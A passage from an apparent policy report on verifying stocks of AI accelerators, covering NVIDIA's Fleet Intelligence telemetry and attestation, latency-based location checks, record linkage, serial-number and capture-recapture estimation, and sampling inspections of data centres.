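NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for every item the agent collects. The agent collects each GPU's serial number for "warranty, RMA workflows, and inventory systems", which is close to the purpose of a registry. The table lists the items in the inventory report that matter most to an inspector, with an assessment of how easily an operator could falsify each one.

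| Item | Use in a registry | Ease of falsifying |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and UUIDs | Matching with sales and repair records | Fairly easy, since the agent reads them through the driver |
| Attestation result | Evidence that a genuine GPU answered | Hard without the chip's key |
| Public network address | Rough location | Easy with a proxy, a computer that relays traffic |
| Site name and coordinates | Comparison with the declared site | Easy, since the operator supplies them |
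| Time of the last check | Showing how long a machine has been silent | Hard, if Nvidia's servers record it |
| Enrolment and removal dates | Tracking changes in the stock | Hard to backdate, but the operator decides when to enrol or remove a machine |

By default, the agent sends health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour and attests every 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The operator can change all these intervals and can switch off the inventory or the attestation. Such flexibility suits a maintenance tool, but an agreement would have to fix the settings and treat any machine that stopped attesting as unverified.

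The health data could help inspectors detect operators who report working GPUs as failed and keep them. The agent records memory errors and whether the GPU has run out of ways to repair them. If an operator reported 780 more failures than normal, and the GPUs had shown no errors up to the day they reportedly failed, inspectors would have a reason to ask for the hardware. But the GPU doesn't sign this data, so an operator who planned ahead could invent the errors.

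Customers can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends these signed reports for audits and regulatory compliance, and explains that the signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the contents are true. Customers can also limit a report to certain sites, groups of machines or dates, so an auditor who receives a signed report on 5,000 GPUs needs to know whether the customer has enrolled more.

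Auditors should read the details as well as the summary. In Nvidia's sample report, one server's integrity check is marked "Verified", but the results underneath show that attestation failed because the nonce didn't match. The report also gives that server a GPU count of four but lists only two serial numbers. These are surely placeholder values that nobody checked for consistency, but a program that read only the status field would have accepted the server.

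Version 1.3 of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* fixed "duplicate serial numbers" for GB200 GPUs, according to the release notes. This matters for counting GB300s by serial number, since they also sit two to a board. It is unclear from the notes whether the software showed one GPU's number twice or the two GPUs on each board shared a number.

### Which GPUs can attest

Fleet Intelligence supports more GPU generations than it can attest. At its general release in May 2026, it supported Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A later version added Ampere and Ada Lovelace data-centre GPUs.

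| Generation | Examples | Can enrol | Can attest in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300, GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin systems | Yes | Yes |

The H100 has a key and can attest in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator. But Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs running outside that mode, and it can do this only for Blackwell and newer chips. For an H100 or A100, Nvidia gets an unsigned serial number read by software.

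This leaves out many of the chips that a registry would most need to verify. The GPUs in Operation Gatekeeper were H100s and H200s, and the repair shops in Shenzhen mostly handled H100s and A100s. The gap will shrink as operators replace older hardware, but that will take years. Accelerators from AMD, Google and Huawei would each need a separate system.

### How location gets into the record

Part of the location data in Fleet Intelligence comes from the operator. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* explains that each server belongs to a "compute zone", intended to represent a data centre or region. The operator names the zone in the agent's settings and can edit its GPS coordinates in Nvidia's service. If somebody moved a server from Johor to Shanghai without changing the settings, it would still belong to the Johor zone.

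The server's public network address gives Nvidia independent but weak evidence of where the server is. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), engineers from banking, telecoms and technology companies, warn in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that proxies and virtual private networks easily defeat this kind of location check. The Fleet Intelligence agent has a setting for a proxy. Many honest data centres use one for security, so their servers may all appear to be at the proxy's location.

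Measuring the delay in a reply is more promising, because nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. Reuters (2025) reported on 10 December that Nvidia had built location verification technology. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, the software times communication between a customer's systems and Nvidia's servers to estimate the systems' location about as precisely as ordinary internet services do. TechInformed added that Nvidia planned to offer the feature on Blackwell first because of its stronger attestation.

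Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a challenge and receives the signed reply five milliseconds later, the GPU must be within 500 kilometres of the server. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,700 kilometres away and would need at least 37 milliseconds. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the GPU could be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network, so a slow reply doesn't show that the GPU has moved.

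The GPU also needs time to produce its signature. If that time varies unpredictably by ten milliseconds, the distance estimate could be wrong by 1,000 kilometres. If Nvidia times only the server's ordinary processor, an operator could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the timing messages and forward the attestation challenges to GPUs in Shanghai. To prevent this, the signed reply itself has to arrive within the time limit. Antipov (2026), in *Маячок в видеокарте?*, a Russian article on the new requirement, notes that Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how it determines location, so outsiders can't tell whether an operator could still do this.

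Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in Shanghai, but not always from one in Singapore, since Johor Bahru is only about 15 miles from central Singapore. It would not be enough to tell a declared data centre from a warehouse down the road, so inspectors would still have to visit.

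Delay measurements are cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommends combining the system with a central chip registry. The registry would provide a declared location to compare with each location check, and the checks could reveal that a chip has moved between inspections.

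### From an optional tool to a requirement

When NVIDIA described the service in December 2025, installing it was optional for customers. Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out GPUs, were among those that tried it before its general release in May 2026. Meanwhile, policymakers in Washington were debating whether to require location checks, as a bill called the Chip Security Act proposed.

In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia began to make the service a condition of doing business. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Nvidia had not yet commented. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers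 would use it to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the American export-control agency, and Nvidia would continue to check sites in person after delivery.

The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress. Bloomberg's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Voltgrid News found no start date in the announcement, and Antipov reports that Nvidia has not said when GPUs it has already sold will have to join.

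Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, enough to fill about 1,400 NVL72 racks. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips from all makers that Epoch AI counts. Even if Nvidia had made only half of those chips, the service would cover about 1% of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's own DGX Cloud has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so Nvidia probably runs more GPUs itself than its customers have enrolled. The company does not say how many of the 100,000 are Blackwells that can attest.

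The requirement should increase coverage, but it applies only to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover a bank, university or government agency that buys GPUs for its own use. American neoclouds are also exempt, even though the front buyers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly claimed to be buying for customers in the United States. Nvidia would presumably enforce the requirement mainly by withholding future supplies. A company that wants to grow will take that threat seriously, but it gives a front company little reason to comply if it plans to close after one large order.

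### Silent devices

A monitored GPU can stop reporting for many reasons. The operator may have unplugged it, moved it to an isolated network or changed a firewall setting. It may have broken down, or somebody may have shipped it to another country. Nvidia can't tell these cases apart on the first day.

Stolen GPUs become easier to distinguish from temporarily faulty ones with time. Suppose that 400 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000 are silent one day, 100 because a smuggler took them and 300 because of temporary faults. If each temporary fault has a 20% chance of ending on any given day, the expected number of faulty GPUs still silent after 30 days is 300 × 0.8³⁰, or about 0.4. Nearly all of the original 400 that were still silent would be stolen. Permanent breakdowns would add about 42 silent GPUs a month if 5% of the fleet fails each year, but the vendor's repair records could account for many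 of those.

When honest owners' GPUs report every day, a long gap in reports is unusual enough to investigate, whereas a gap in warranty records means little. Which GPUs stop reporting also helps to identify the cause. If one GPU stops and the other seven in the server carry on, it has probably failed, or somebody has removed the module. If a whole rack stops, the cause is more likely to be a power cut, a network fault or somebody taking the rack away.

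The software keeps some of the information that such an investigation would need. It shows when each machine last made contact, and its inventory report still lists machines that an operator has removed, with the date of removal. But NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. GPUs often work for five years or more, so a registry would have to keep its own copy of the history.

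None of this helps with a GPU that has never reported. The GB300 rack that apparently went from a Malaysian customer to Shanghai would have stopped reporting if the customer had enrolled it first. If it went straight to Shanghai in its crate, it would never have sent a report. Vendors could close this gap by requiring buyers to enrol each unit within, say, 30 days of delivery, and following up on units that had not reported by then.

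Some honest operators can't meet that requirement, because military and intelligence agencies and some companies keep their most sensitive computers off the internet. The agent's offline mode only saves data to files on the operator's own disk. Those files could support a declaration, but the operator could edit them before handing them over. They also can't prove that a GPU is still there without a fresh challenge from outside.

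Inspectors could issue the challenge on site from a laptop containing the latest reference values and certificate information. They would send each selected GPU a new nonce and check the signature it returns. This would work for Blackwell and later GPUs if the inspected state let the inspectors connect a device or pass messages to the server. The operator would probably want to inspect the laptop first. Between visits, these GPUs would send no reports, so they would need more frequent inspections or seals that show whether anyone has removed a GPU.

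A diverted GPU might keep reporting. Its new holder could keep the agent running behind a proxy in Malaysia and send reports with valid signatures every day. A registry that investigated only devices that had stopped reporting would miss it. Getting better at detecting missing reports would give smugglers more reason to keep sending them, so the registry would still need timing checks and visits to GPUs that seem to be in order.

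### Objections from operators

Operators have reasons to dislike software that reports to their supplier, and the clearest public complaint is about paperwork. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, says that customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He worries mainly about the wider export rules, which he thinks could result in "vilifying an entire region". He is willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helps his customers get approval for GPUs.

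The security objection is more serious. The agent sends Nvidia the names and network addresses of the customer's servers, along with their software versions, which the service checks against a database of known vulnerabilities. Anyone who broke into the service could obtain a list of machines to attack and the weaknesses of each. For a government data centre, even the number of GPUs may be secret.

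Nvidia answers that customers can inspect the agent. It has published the source code, and operators can save a sample of the data to see what the agent sends. However, the installation guide also requires a monitoring package with "proprietary" in its name, so customers may not be able to examine everything that runs. The open code also creates a problem for inspectors, because a dishonest operator can modify the agent to report false serial numbers and temperatures. Only the signed part of the report would be protected against this tampering.

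Some customers fear that a tool for locating GPUs could also disable them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips have no back doors or kill switches. According to Antipov, the Fleet Intelligence agent's developers say it can't shut down a GPU remotely. Nvidia could still revoke a GPU's certificate. The GPU would keep computing but fail attestation, which could matter a great deal if a treaty treated every unverified GPU as a violation.

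Cloud companies may also have commercial reasons not to share data with Nvidia, which decides whose orders to fill and runs a cloud service of its own. The agent reports how busy each GPU is and how much power it draws, and Nvidia could use this to estimate how well a company's business is doing. A registry doesn't need this information, and the operator can already stop the agent from sending performance data while leaving the inventory and attestation on. An agreement could make this the standard setting.

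Customers of many neoclouds could also remove the agent, because these companies rent out entire servers and let the customer control the operating system. Nvidia's release notes mention an "out-of-band" collector, which presumably reads data through the server's management controller and would keep working if the agent were removed. The cloud company controls that route, though, so the collector protects the record from customers but not from the company itself.

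## Joining the records and estimating what is missing

Nvidia's monitoring service covers perhaps 1% of the company's GPUs, so a registry would have to take most of its entries from factory logs, server makers' build records, sales files, support contracts and repair files. None of these covers a chip's whole path from the factory to a data centre, but together they might. Even a well-joined list can omit chips, so inspectors need a way to estimate how many are missing.

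### Choosing a unit and linking the files

For most data-centre accelerators, the best unit to count is the finished chip package, however many dies it contains. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, Huang was counting dies, and the number of GPUs was three million. A registry that also counted each die as a GPU would list three million GPUs that don't exist, and inspectors would be sent to look for them.

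Each entry also needs a key, a value that no other entry shares. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, GPUs on one board may share a serial number, so the key should combine the maker, part number, serial number and, where available, UUID.

Linking means joining two files through a number that appears in both. A build record links a module to its server, and a sales record links the server to its buyer. A support contract can add the address. If 95% of modules have a build record, 98% of servers have a sales record and 90% of those have a reliable address, the registry can place about 84% of modules at a site (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90).

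Small differences in format can prevent records of the same GPU from matching. One sample serial number in NVIDIA's customer guide is 0002622210000. A spreadsheet that treats it as an ordinary number will drop the first three zeros, and the entry will no longer match the one in another file. Storing serial numbers as text prevents this, but somebody has to check that every company did so.

Analysts can link records even when the obvious number is missing. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how American analysts in London identified the maker of part of a German V-2 rocket that had fallen in Sweden. The rocket carried no manufacturers' names, but one part had a small inspector's stamp, number 109. In their files, the analysts found the same stamp on artillery shells marked with the factory code "aux". Other stamps used by that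 factory appeared with the symbol "P*" on older ammunition, made before the Germans introduced codes, and the symbol led the analysts to Polte in Magdeburg. German information confirmed the answer after the war.

Shipping papers can help show that a server reached its buyer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing export licences with carriers' tracking data, waybills, and warehouses' receiving reports and inventory logs. They rate such checks as not very effective, because companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure ownership structures. American record-keeping rules don't generally require buyers to keep inventory logs, except for approved foreign data centres called Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep logs and report to BIS twice a year.

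### The balance, with an example

Once the files are linked, the registry can calculate what each site should hold:

closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − retirements

Suppose a count on 1 January finds eight modules at a small site, numbered 1001 to 1008, all in server S1. During the year, server S2 arrives with modules 1009 to 1016. Module 1003 fails, and the vendor takes it back and sends 1017 as a replacement. The operator scraps module 1005 in front of a witness and leaves its slot empty. Nine modules have arrived, one has left and one has been scrapped, so the book inventory is 8 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 15.

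The operator's year-end declaration has 16 rows, but one serial number appears twice, so it lists 15 different numbers, as many as the book inventory. Comparing only the totals would miss the problems in the individual entries.

| Serial number | Vendors' records | Operator's declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001, 1002, 1004, 1006–1008 | In S1 | In S1 | Matched |
| 1009–1015 | In S2 | In S2 | Matched |
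| 1012, second row | No second unit | In S1, slot 5 | Duplicated |
| 1003 | Returned to the vendor | In S1, slot 3 | Unmatched; the repair file explains it |
| 1017 | Sent to replace 1003 | Not listed | Unmatched; the repair file explains it |
| 1016 | In S2 | Not listed | Unexplained |
| 2240 | Not at this site | In S2 | Unexplained |

The operator evidently forgot to update the list after the repair. The duplicate may also be a typing mistake, but its second row refers to the slot that should be empty, so somebody should check that slot before deleting the row. If a module there reports the number 1012, one of the two modules with that number has a copied identity.

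That leaves 1016, which has disappeared, and 2240, which has no recorded reason to be there. The operator may have bought 2240 second-hand after 1016 broke, or sold 1016 and put 2240 in its place. If the vendors' files show that 2240 went to a company in Thailand, the inspectors can question that company too.

A large registry would produce many such entries. Repairs alone will keep creating pairs like 1003 and 1017, although the rate is uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre where staff replaced only about 0.45% a year, a tenth of the rate assumed in the repair examples above. At that rate, a list of a million accelerators would still gain 4,500 pairs a year. If only 0.1% of a million entries stay unexplained, that is 1,000 accelerators, enough to hide a serious violation, so inspectors can't dismiss the unexplained entries as clerical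 errors.

Transfers between declared holders provide a further check, because each unit that one holder records sending should also appear in another holder's records as received. If a Malaysian company records the sale of 72 GPUs and nobody records receiving them, the registry can start its search with that sale. Units in transit need their own category, with a time limit, so that holders can't account for missing units indefinitely by saying they are on a lorry or in a warehouse.

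The balance can't correct a wrong opening count. If the first declaration omits 10,000 accelerators and nobody ever records moving them, every later balance will omit them too and still add up, so finding them requires evidence from outside the balance.

### Estimating production from serial numbers

In the Second World War, the Allies wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making, and German factories stamped serial numbers on them. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards, high numbers on a few captured ones suggest a large total.

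Let N be the unknown total, k the number of serial numbers seen, and m the highest of them. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the estimate in two steps. For a random sample, they first calculate the probability of each possible highest number and use these probabilities to find its average value:

average highest number = k(N + 1) ÷ (k + 1)

They then put the observed m in place of the average and solve for N:

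estimated N = m + m/k − 1

If the highest of 20 observed serial numbers is 9,600, the estimated total is m + m/k − 1 = 9,600 + 480 − 1 = 10,079, where m is the highest number and k is how many were observed. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) explains that m/k − 1 is the average gap between the observed numbers. Adding it to m assumes that the unseen stretch above the highest number is about as long as a typical gap below it.

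Twenty numbers give a fairly tight estimate. The total can't be below 9,600. If it were 11,150, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 20 numbers would be 9,600 or lower.

The method did far better than conventional intelligence. According to Clark and colleagues, it estimated that 327 tanks were produced in August 1942, while the intelligence estimate was 1,550 and German records later showed 342. It was less accurate for June 1940, estimating 169 tanks against a true figure of 122, but the intelligence estimate was 1,000.

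The wartime analysts had to adjust their estimates because the tanks' chassis numbers had gaps. Ruggles and Brodie explain that a central authority gave each producer bands of numbers, and that a new model always began in a fresh block of 100. When a model ended partway through a block, the remaining numbers went unused. The analysts noticed that 42% of their Mark II numbers fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10% in the highest quarter, so they reduced their estimates. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because each type of tank had only one or two unbroken series.

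The sample also has to be close to random. The analysts had begun with tyres, many of them from aircraft shot down over Britain. Aircraft tyres were about 15% of German production but almost 60% of the sample, so the analysts had to treat them separately from truck tyres.

The formula assumes a random sample, which would be hard to get for accelerators. Their serial numbers appear in loan filings, seizures and repair shops, often a whole shipment at a time. Suppose a factory has made 10,000 modules and investigators seize one box of 20, numbered 4,001 to 4,020. The formula gives 4,220, less than half the true total, because 20 consecutive numbers provide little more information than a single number.

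### What accelerator serial numbers look like

Nvidia has published the serial number format for at least one of its products, the Jetson Xavier NX, a small computing module that is not a data-centre GPU (NVIDIA, 2022). The number has 13 digits. The first three identify the contract manufacturer, the next two give the week, the next two give the year, and the last six are a counter that rises by one for each assembly built that week.

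Data-centre GPUs appear to use the same layout, so the 165 at the start of the serial number in Lenovo's GB300 output is probably a manufacturer's code. In NVIDIA's sample reply for an HGX baseboard, however, the serial number would indicate week 17 of 2019 under this layout, but the production date next to it is April 2021. Those may well be placeholder values.

Even if the layout is right, it is unclear what the counter counts. The rack in Lenovo's output has the counter 187334. If the counter restarted each week and covered only racks, Nvidia would have built at least 187,334 racks in one week, containing about 13.5 million GPUs. That is more than four times the number of Blackwell GPUs it had shipped outside China by October 2025. So the counter must cover other products, continue from week to week, or follow some other rule.

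A weekly counter would also turn one estimate into dozens. Analysts would need a sample for each factory and each week, and the counter might not start at 1. Clark and colleagues have a formula for an unknown starting number, which uses the spread s between the lowest and highest numbers seen:

estimated N = s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

Twenty serial numbers between 52,300 and 61,300 have a spread of 9,000 and give an estimate of 9,946. But it would take luck to find 20 numbers from a single week at a single factory.

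The method is more promising as a test of a manufacturer's declaration. Suppose a chipmaker declares a production run of 9,000 units, numbered from 1 without gaps. An inspector who finds a genuine unit numbered 9,600 has disproved the declaration without needing a random sample or a formula. A state that foresaw this test could have its chipmaker assign numbers at random, so an agreement would have to fix the numbering rule in advance.

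### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on two lists of accelerators. Suppose one list has 60,000 accelerators, the other has 50,000, and 40,000 are on both.

The first list contains 40,000 of the 50,000 units on the second list, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all accelerators, there are 60,000 ÷ 0.8 = 75,000 in total. In general:

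estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both

The two lists together contain 60,000 + 50,000 − 40,000 = 70,000 different units, so about 5,000 are on neither.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a unit on one list is no more likely than any other unit to be on the second. Vendors' records often aren't independent. If a company copies its 50,000-unit support file from its 60,000-unit sales file, every unit in the support file will also be in the sales file. The formula then gives 60,000 × 50,000 ÷ 50,000 = 60,000, so no units appear to be missing, but the copied file provides no evidence that the sales file is complete.

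Poor matching has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If 1,000 of the 40,000 shared entries fail to match because of dropped zeros or recent repairs, the estimate rises from 75,000 to about 76,900, which adds 1,900 accelerators that don't exist. Both lists also have to cover the same models, places and dates, since a unit sold after one list closed could never have been on it.

Good pairs of lists come from organisations that recorded serial numbers for different reasons. For example, a vendor's sales file could be paired with a bank's register of pledged equipment or with the records of China's independent repairers. The two lists in each pair are unlikely to be fully independent, but neither is a copy of the other.

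Capture-recapture can't count units that were deliberately kept off both lists. Suppose a government hides another 10,000 accelerators this way. The true total is now 85,000, but the lists still have 60,000 and 50,000 entries with 40,000 in common, so the estimate is still 75,000. It would be the same if the government had hidden 100,000. The method can estimate how many units careless record-keeping has missed, because carelessness affects each list somewhat at random, whereas the hidden units had no chance of appearing on either list.

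Serial numbers make this kind of hiding harder, because a hidden unit still uses up a number. If the 10,000 secret accelerators came off the same production line as the other 75,000, the visible units would have numbers spread up to about 85,000, and the tank formula would give roughly the right total. A state that buys its chips from a foreign company would find this hard to avoid, but a state with its own chipmaker could give the secret units a separate series or no numbers at all.

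### Chips that customer records miss

Some large groups of accelerators don't appear in vendors' customer records even when nobody is hiding anything. The estimates in the table overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Group | Why customer records miss it | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Google designs them and uses most of them itself | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips | Amazon does the same | Over 1.4 million chips by February 2026 |
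| Huawei's Ascend chips | Huawei may refuse to share its files | 200,000 to 805,000 made in 2025 |
| Nvidia GPUs past a three-year warranty | Owners no longer have a warranty claim to make | About 0.75 to 1.1 million sold from February 2022 to January 2023 alone |
| Nvidia GPUs sold before collection began | No rule required anyone to register them | About 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, outside China |

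Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs are equivalent to 3.1 to 4.5 million H100s, and that its whole stock, including Nvidia GPUs, is equivalent to around 5 million, or a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The TPUs alone are therefore about a fifth of the world total, and an inventory built from the customers of Nvidia, AMD and the server makers would include none of them.

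Outsiders have to estimate the number of TPUs from Google's spending. Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and the orders to TSMC. Epoch AI's sales method divides an estimate of what Google paid Broadcom by a price for each model. The roughly $12 billion Google spent in 2025 would buy about 2.9 million of the v6e model at $4,100 each, or 1 million of the v7 at $12,000, so the result depends heavily on the mix of models. Broadcom should have an exact count of what it delivered, which would be a better source for a registry than any estimate.

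Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its data on chip owners assigns all TPUs to Google for now, but notes that Broadcom plans to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic. Those sales should create the customer records that in-house TPUs lack. Epoch AI leaves Meta's and Microsoft's own chips out of its counts because those companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

Even a careful outside estimate of a company's chips can be far too high. In January 2026, Epoch AI used evidence about Amazon's data centres to estimate that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon said that it had "landed" 1.4 million. An inspector who trusted the estimate would have accused Amazon of hiding more than a million chips that it didn't have.

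The estimates for Huawei are even further apart. Epoch AI lists 2025 forecasts of 805,000 Ascend chips from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 700,000 from the brokerage Bernstein, and a figure of only 200,000 from the US Commerce Department. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. A rival without Huawei's files has no good way to choose between these figures.

Nvidia and the server makers did record selling Nvidia's older GPUs, but those records may not have been updated for years. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products at $11.3 billion between February 2022 and January 2023, when an A100 cost about $10,000 to $15,000. That implies about 750,000 to 1.1 million GPUs. If their warranties lasted three years, all had expired by January 2026. Epoch thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, so many of these GPUs are probably still running.

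Public estimates are also weakest for this old stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* goes back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. These estimates are good enough for studying the industry's growth, but an inventory check has to find discrepancies of a few hundred chips.

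Smuggled GPUs don't belong in the table, because a vendor sold each of them to somebody and its files should list them under the wrong holder. Epoch AI estimates that China owns just over 5% of the world's computing power, not counting smuggled chips. Joining records could show that a declared holder no longer has the smuggled GPUs, which is a problem of correctness. Completeness would also be a problem if the new holder's government left them off its own declaration.

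### Capping the total at the factory

Every accelerator, whoever designs or buys it, has to pass through a foundry and a packaging plant, so their output caps the number of chips of each model that can exist. If declarations and confirmed retirements account for all of a plant's output, no undeclared chips from that plant can exist.

A forecast based on packaging has already proved useful for Amazon's chips. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's planned packaging to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI considers this quite consistent with the 1.4 million that Amazon later reported for the whole period since launch. The forecast was much closer to Amazon's figure than Epoch's own estimate of 2.5 million, which came almost a year later.

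Where in the factory the count takes place matters. Suppose a foundry's logs show 20,000 wafers of one design, with 60 dies on each, and 70% of the dies work. That gives 840,000 good dies, enough for 420,000 packages at two dies per package. If packaging spoils 2% of them, 411,600 finished accelerators remain. If the declarations add up to 400,000, then 11,600 are unaccounted for.

But if the share of working dies was really 68%, the factory could have made only about 399,800, and nothing is missing. A manufacturer under suspicion would have reason to claim the lower figure. Inspectors can avoid this dispute by counting finished packages after testing and recording the serial number fused into each one. They can then use wafer and memory deliveries to check roughly whether the plant is reporting all its output.

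Counts of parts alone can overstate the number of finished products. Ruggles and Brodie report that serial numbers on components of the German V-1 flying bomb showed production rising sharply, which didn't fit the known rate of launches. Analysts later learned that a shortage of sheet metal was holding up assembly while the other parts kept coming. Dies can pile up in the same way when memory is scarce, so if there are more dies than declared accelerators can account for, the extra dies may be in storage. Inspectors would need to count that stock too.

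Scher and Thiergart propose putting inspectors and cameras in chip factories, interviewing employees and auditing inventories. These measures are meant to confirm each plant's capacity and detect unauthorised production or distribution. Combined with chain-of-custody records, which document each transfer and storage of components, they could make the list of new chips nearly complete from the day monitoring begins.

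For chips that already exist, the cap depends on old production logs. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips designed outside China, so its logs and those of the packaging firms could cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, including the in-house chips missing from customer records. The logs would show how many chips were made, but the registry would still have to establish how many have since been scrapped.

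Inspectors would also need to count the packages leaving China's own factories. If they counted every package leaving TSMC's suppliers and plants but none leaving Huawei's, the highest and lowest estimates of Ascend production for 2025 alone would still differ by about 600,000 chips.

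## Sampling inspections against the list

A registry can match every vendor's files and still be wrong about which chips are in the racks, so inspectors have to check in person. Because reading every GPU's serial number at every site would take too long, they would check a sample. How much the sample proves depends on where they draw it from and what they do when a number doesn't match.

### An inspection in a data hall

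Take an operator that declares 100,000 GPUs in 1,389 racks of 72, the last of them not quite full. An inspection might run as follows:

1. The registry freezes the list at a stated hour, such as midnight on Sunday. The operator reports later repairs and moves separately.
2. Inspectors give 24 hours' notice. This leaves time to arrange passes and escorts, but hardly enough to fly GPUs back from another country and install them.
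3. On arrival, the inspectors and the operator each hand over a random number in a sealed envelope. They open both envelopes, and a program that both sides have examined uses the sum to pick entries from the list. Neither side can steer the draw.
4. At each selected position, inspectors read the GPU's serial number and UUID through the driver and again through the server's management controller. For a few dozen units, a technician also pulls the server so that they can read the module's label.
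5. Any selected GPU that supports attestation signs a fresh challenge on the spot.
6. Inspectors pick more units directly from the floor and look them up in the list.
7. Both sides write down every mismatch, and the operator has a fixed time to resolve each one.

The list has to be final before inspectors draw the sample, and the inspection has to follow soon after the draw. If the operator could still edit the list after the draw, it could mark a missing GPU as scrapped. If it learned the sample a week ahead, it could bring back only those few hundred GPUs and leave the rest abroad.

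Reading the serial number from both the label and the electronics takes longer, but it guards against dummy servers and altered software. If a module's two numbers don't match, somebody has changed a part or tampered with an identifier.

### Checking in both directions

Inspectors can pick entries from the list and look for the units on site (a list-to-floor test), or pick units on site and look for them in the list (a floor-to-list test). Financial auditors use both tests on warehouse stock.

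A small site might have 1,000 entries on its list, with ten of the listed GPUs missing and 50 unlisted GPUs running in a back room. Inspectors who pick entries from the list and look for the matching GPUs can discover the ten missing units, but even checking all 1,000 entries would not reveal the 50 unlisted ones. Inspectors can find those by picking GPUs at the site and checking whether they are listed, though this method cannot detect the missing units.

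The floor-to-list test needs a random draw of its own. If inspectors stop at whatever rack the escort walks them past, the escort chooses the sample. The inspectors would first have to walk the whole building, number every rack position, shelf and storeroom, and then draw at random from those numbers. They also need the right to open any door, since a locked room can hold many GPUs.

Neither test covers a building that the state hasn't declared. To find hidden sites, Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Sampling can still produce a lead, because a GPU missing from its declared site must be somewhere else, and inspectors can trace an unlisted GPU to the buyer it was shipped to. But if a state filled a secret site with GPUs that were never on any list, neither test would show a discrepancy at its declared sites, and inspectors would have to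 rely on production totals and other estimates of completeness.

### How many units to check

Nuclear inspectors choose their sample sizes with a short formula that works equally well for chips. In it, N is the number of units on the list, D is the number of missing units that would matter, n is the number of units inspectors check, and β is the chance they accept of finding none of the D missing units.

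Each listed unit has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so a missing unit escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. All D missing units escape with a chance of roughly

(1 − n/N)^D

This is slightly too high. Once one missing unit has escaped, the n selections have to come from one fewer unit, so the next is a little more likely to be among them. The error makes the sample a little larger than it has to be. Setting the expression equal to β and taking the D-th root of both sides gives 1 − n/N = β^(1/D), and therefore

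n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

In nuclear safeguards, D depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium, so D is four if a store holds plutonium in 2-kilogram items. For accelerators, D depends on the rule the agreement is meant to protect. Under the MIRI draft treaty, D might be 780 H100s, enough for a forbidden training run.

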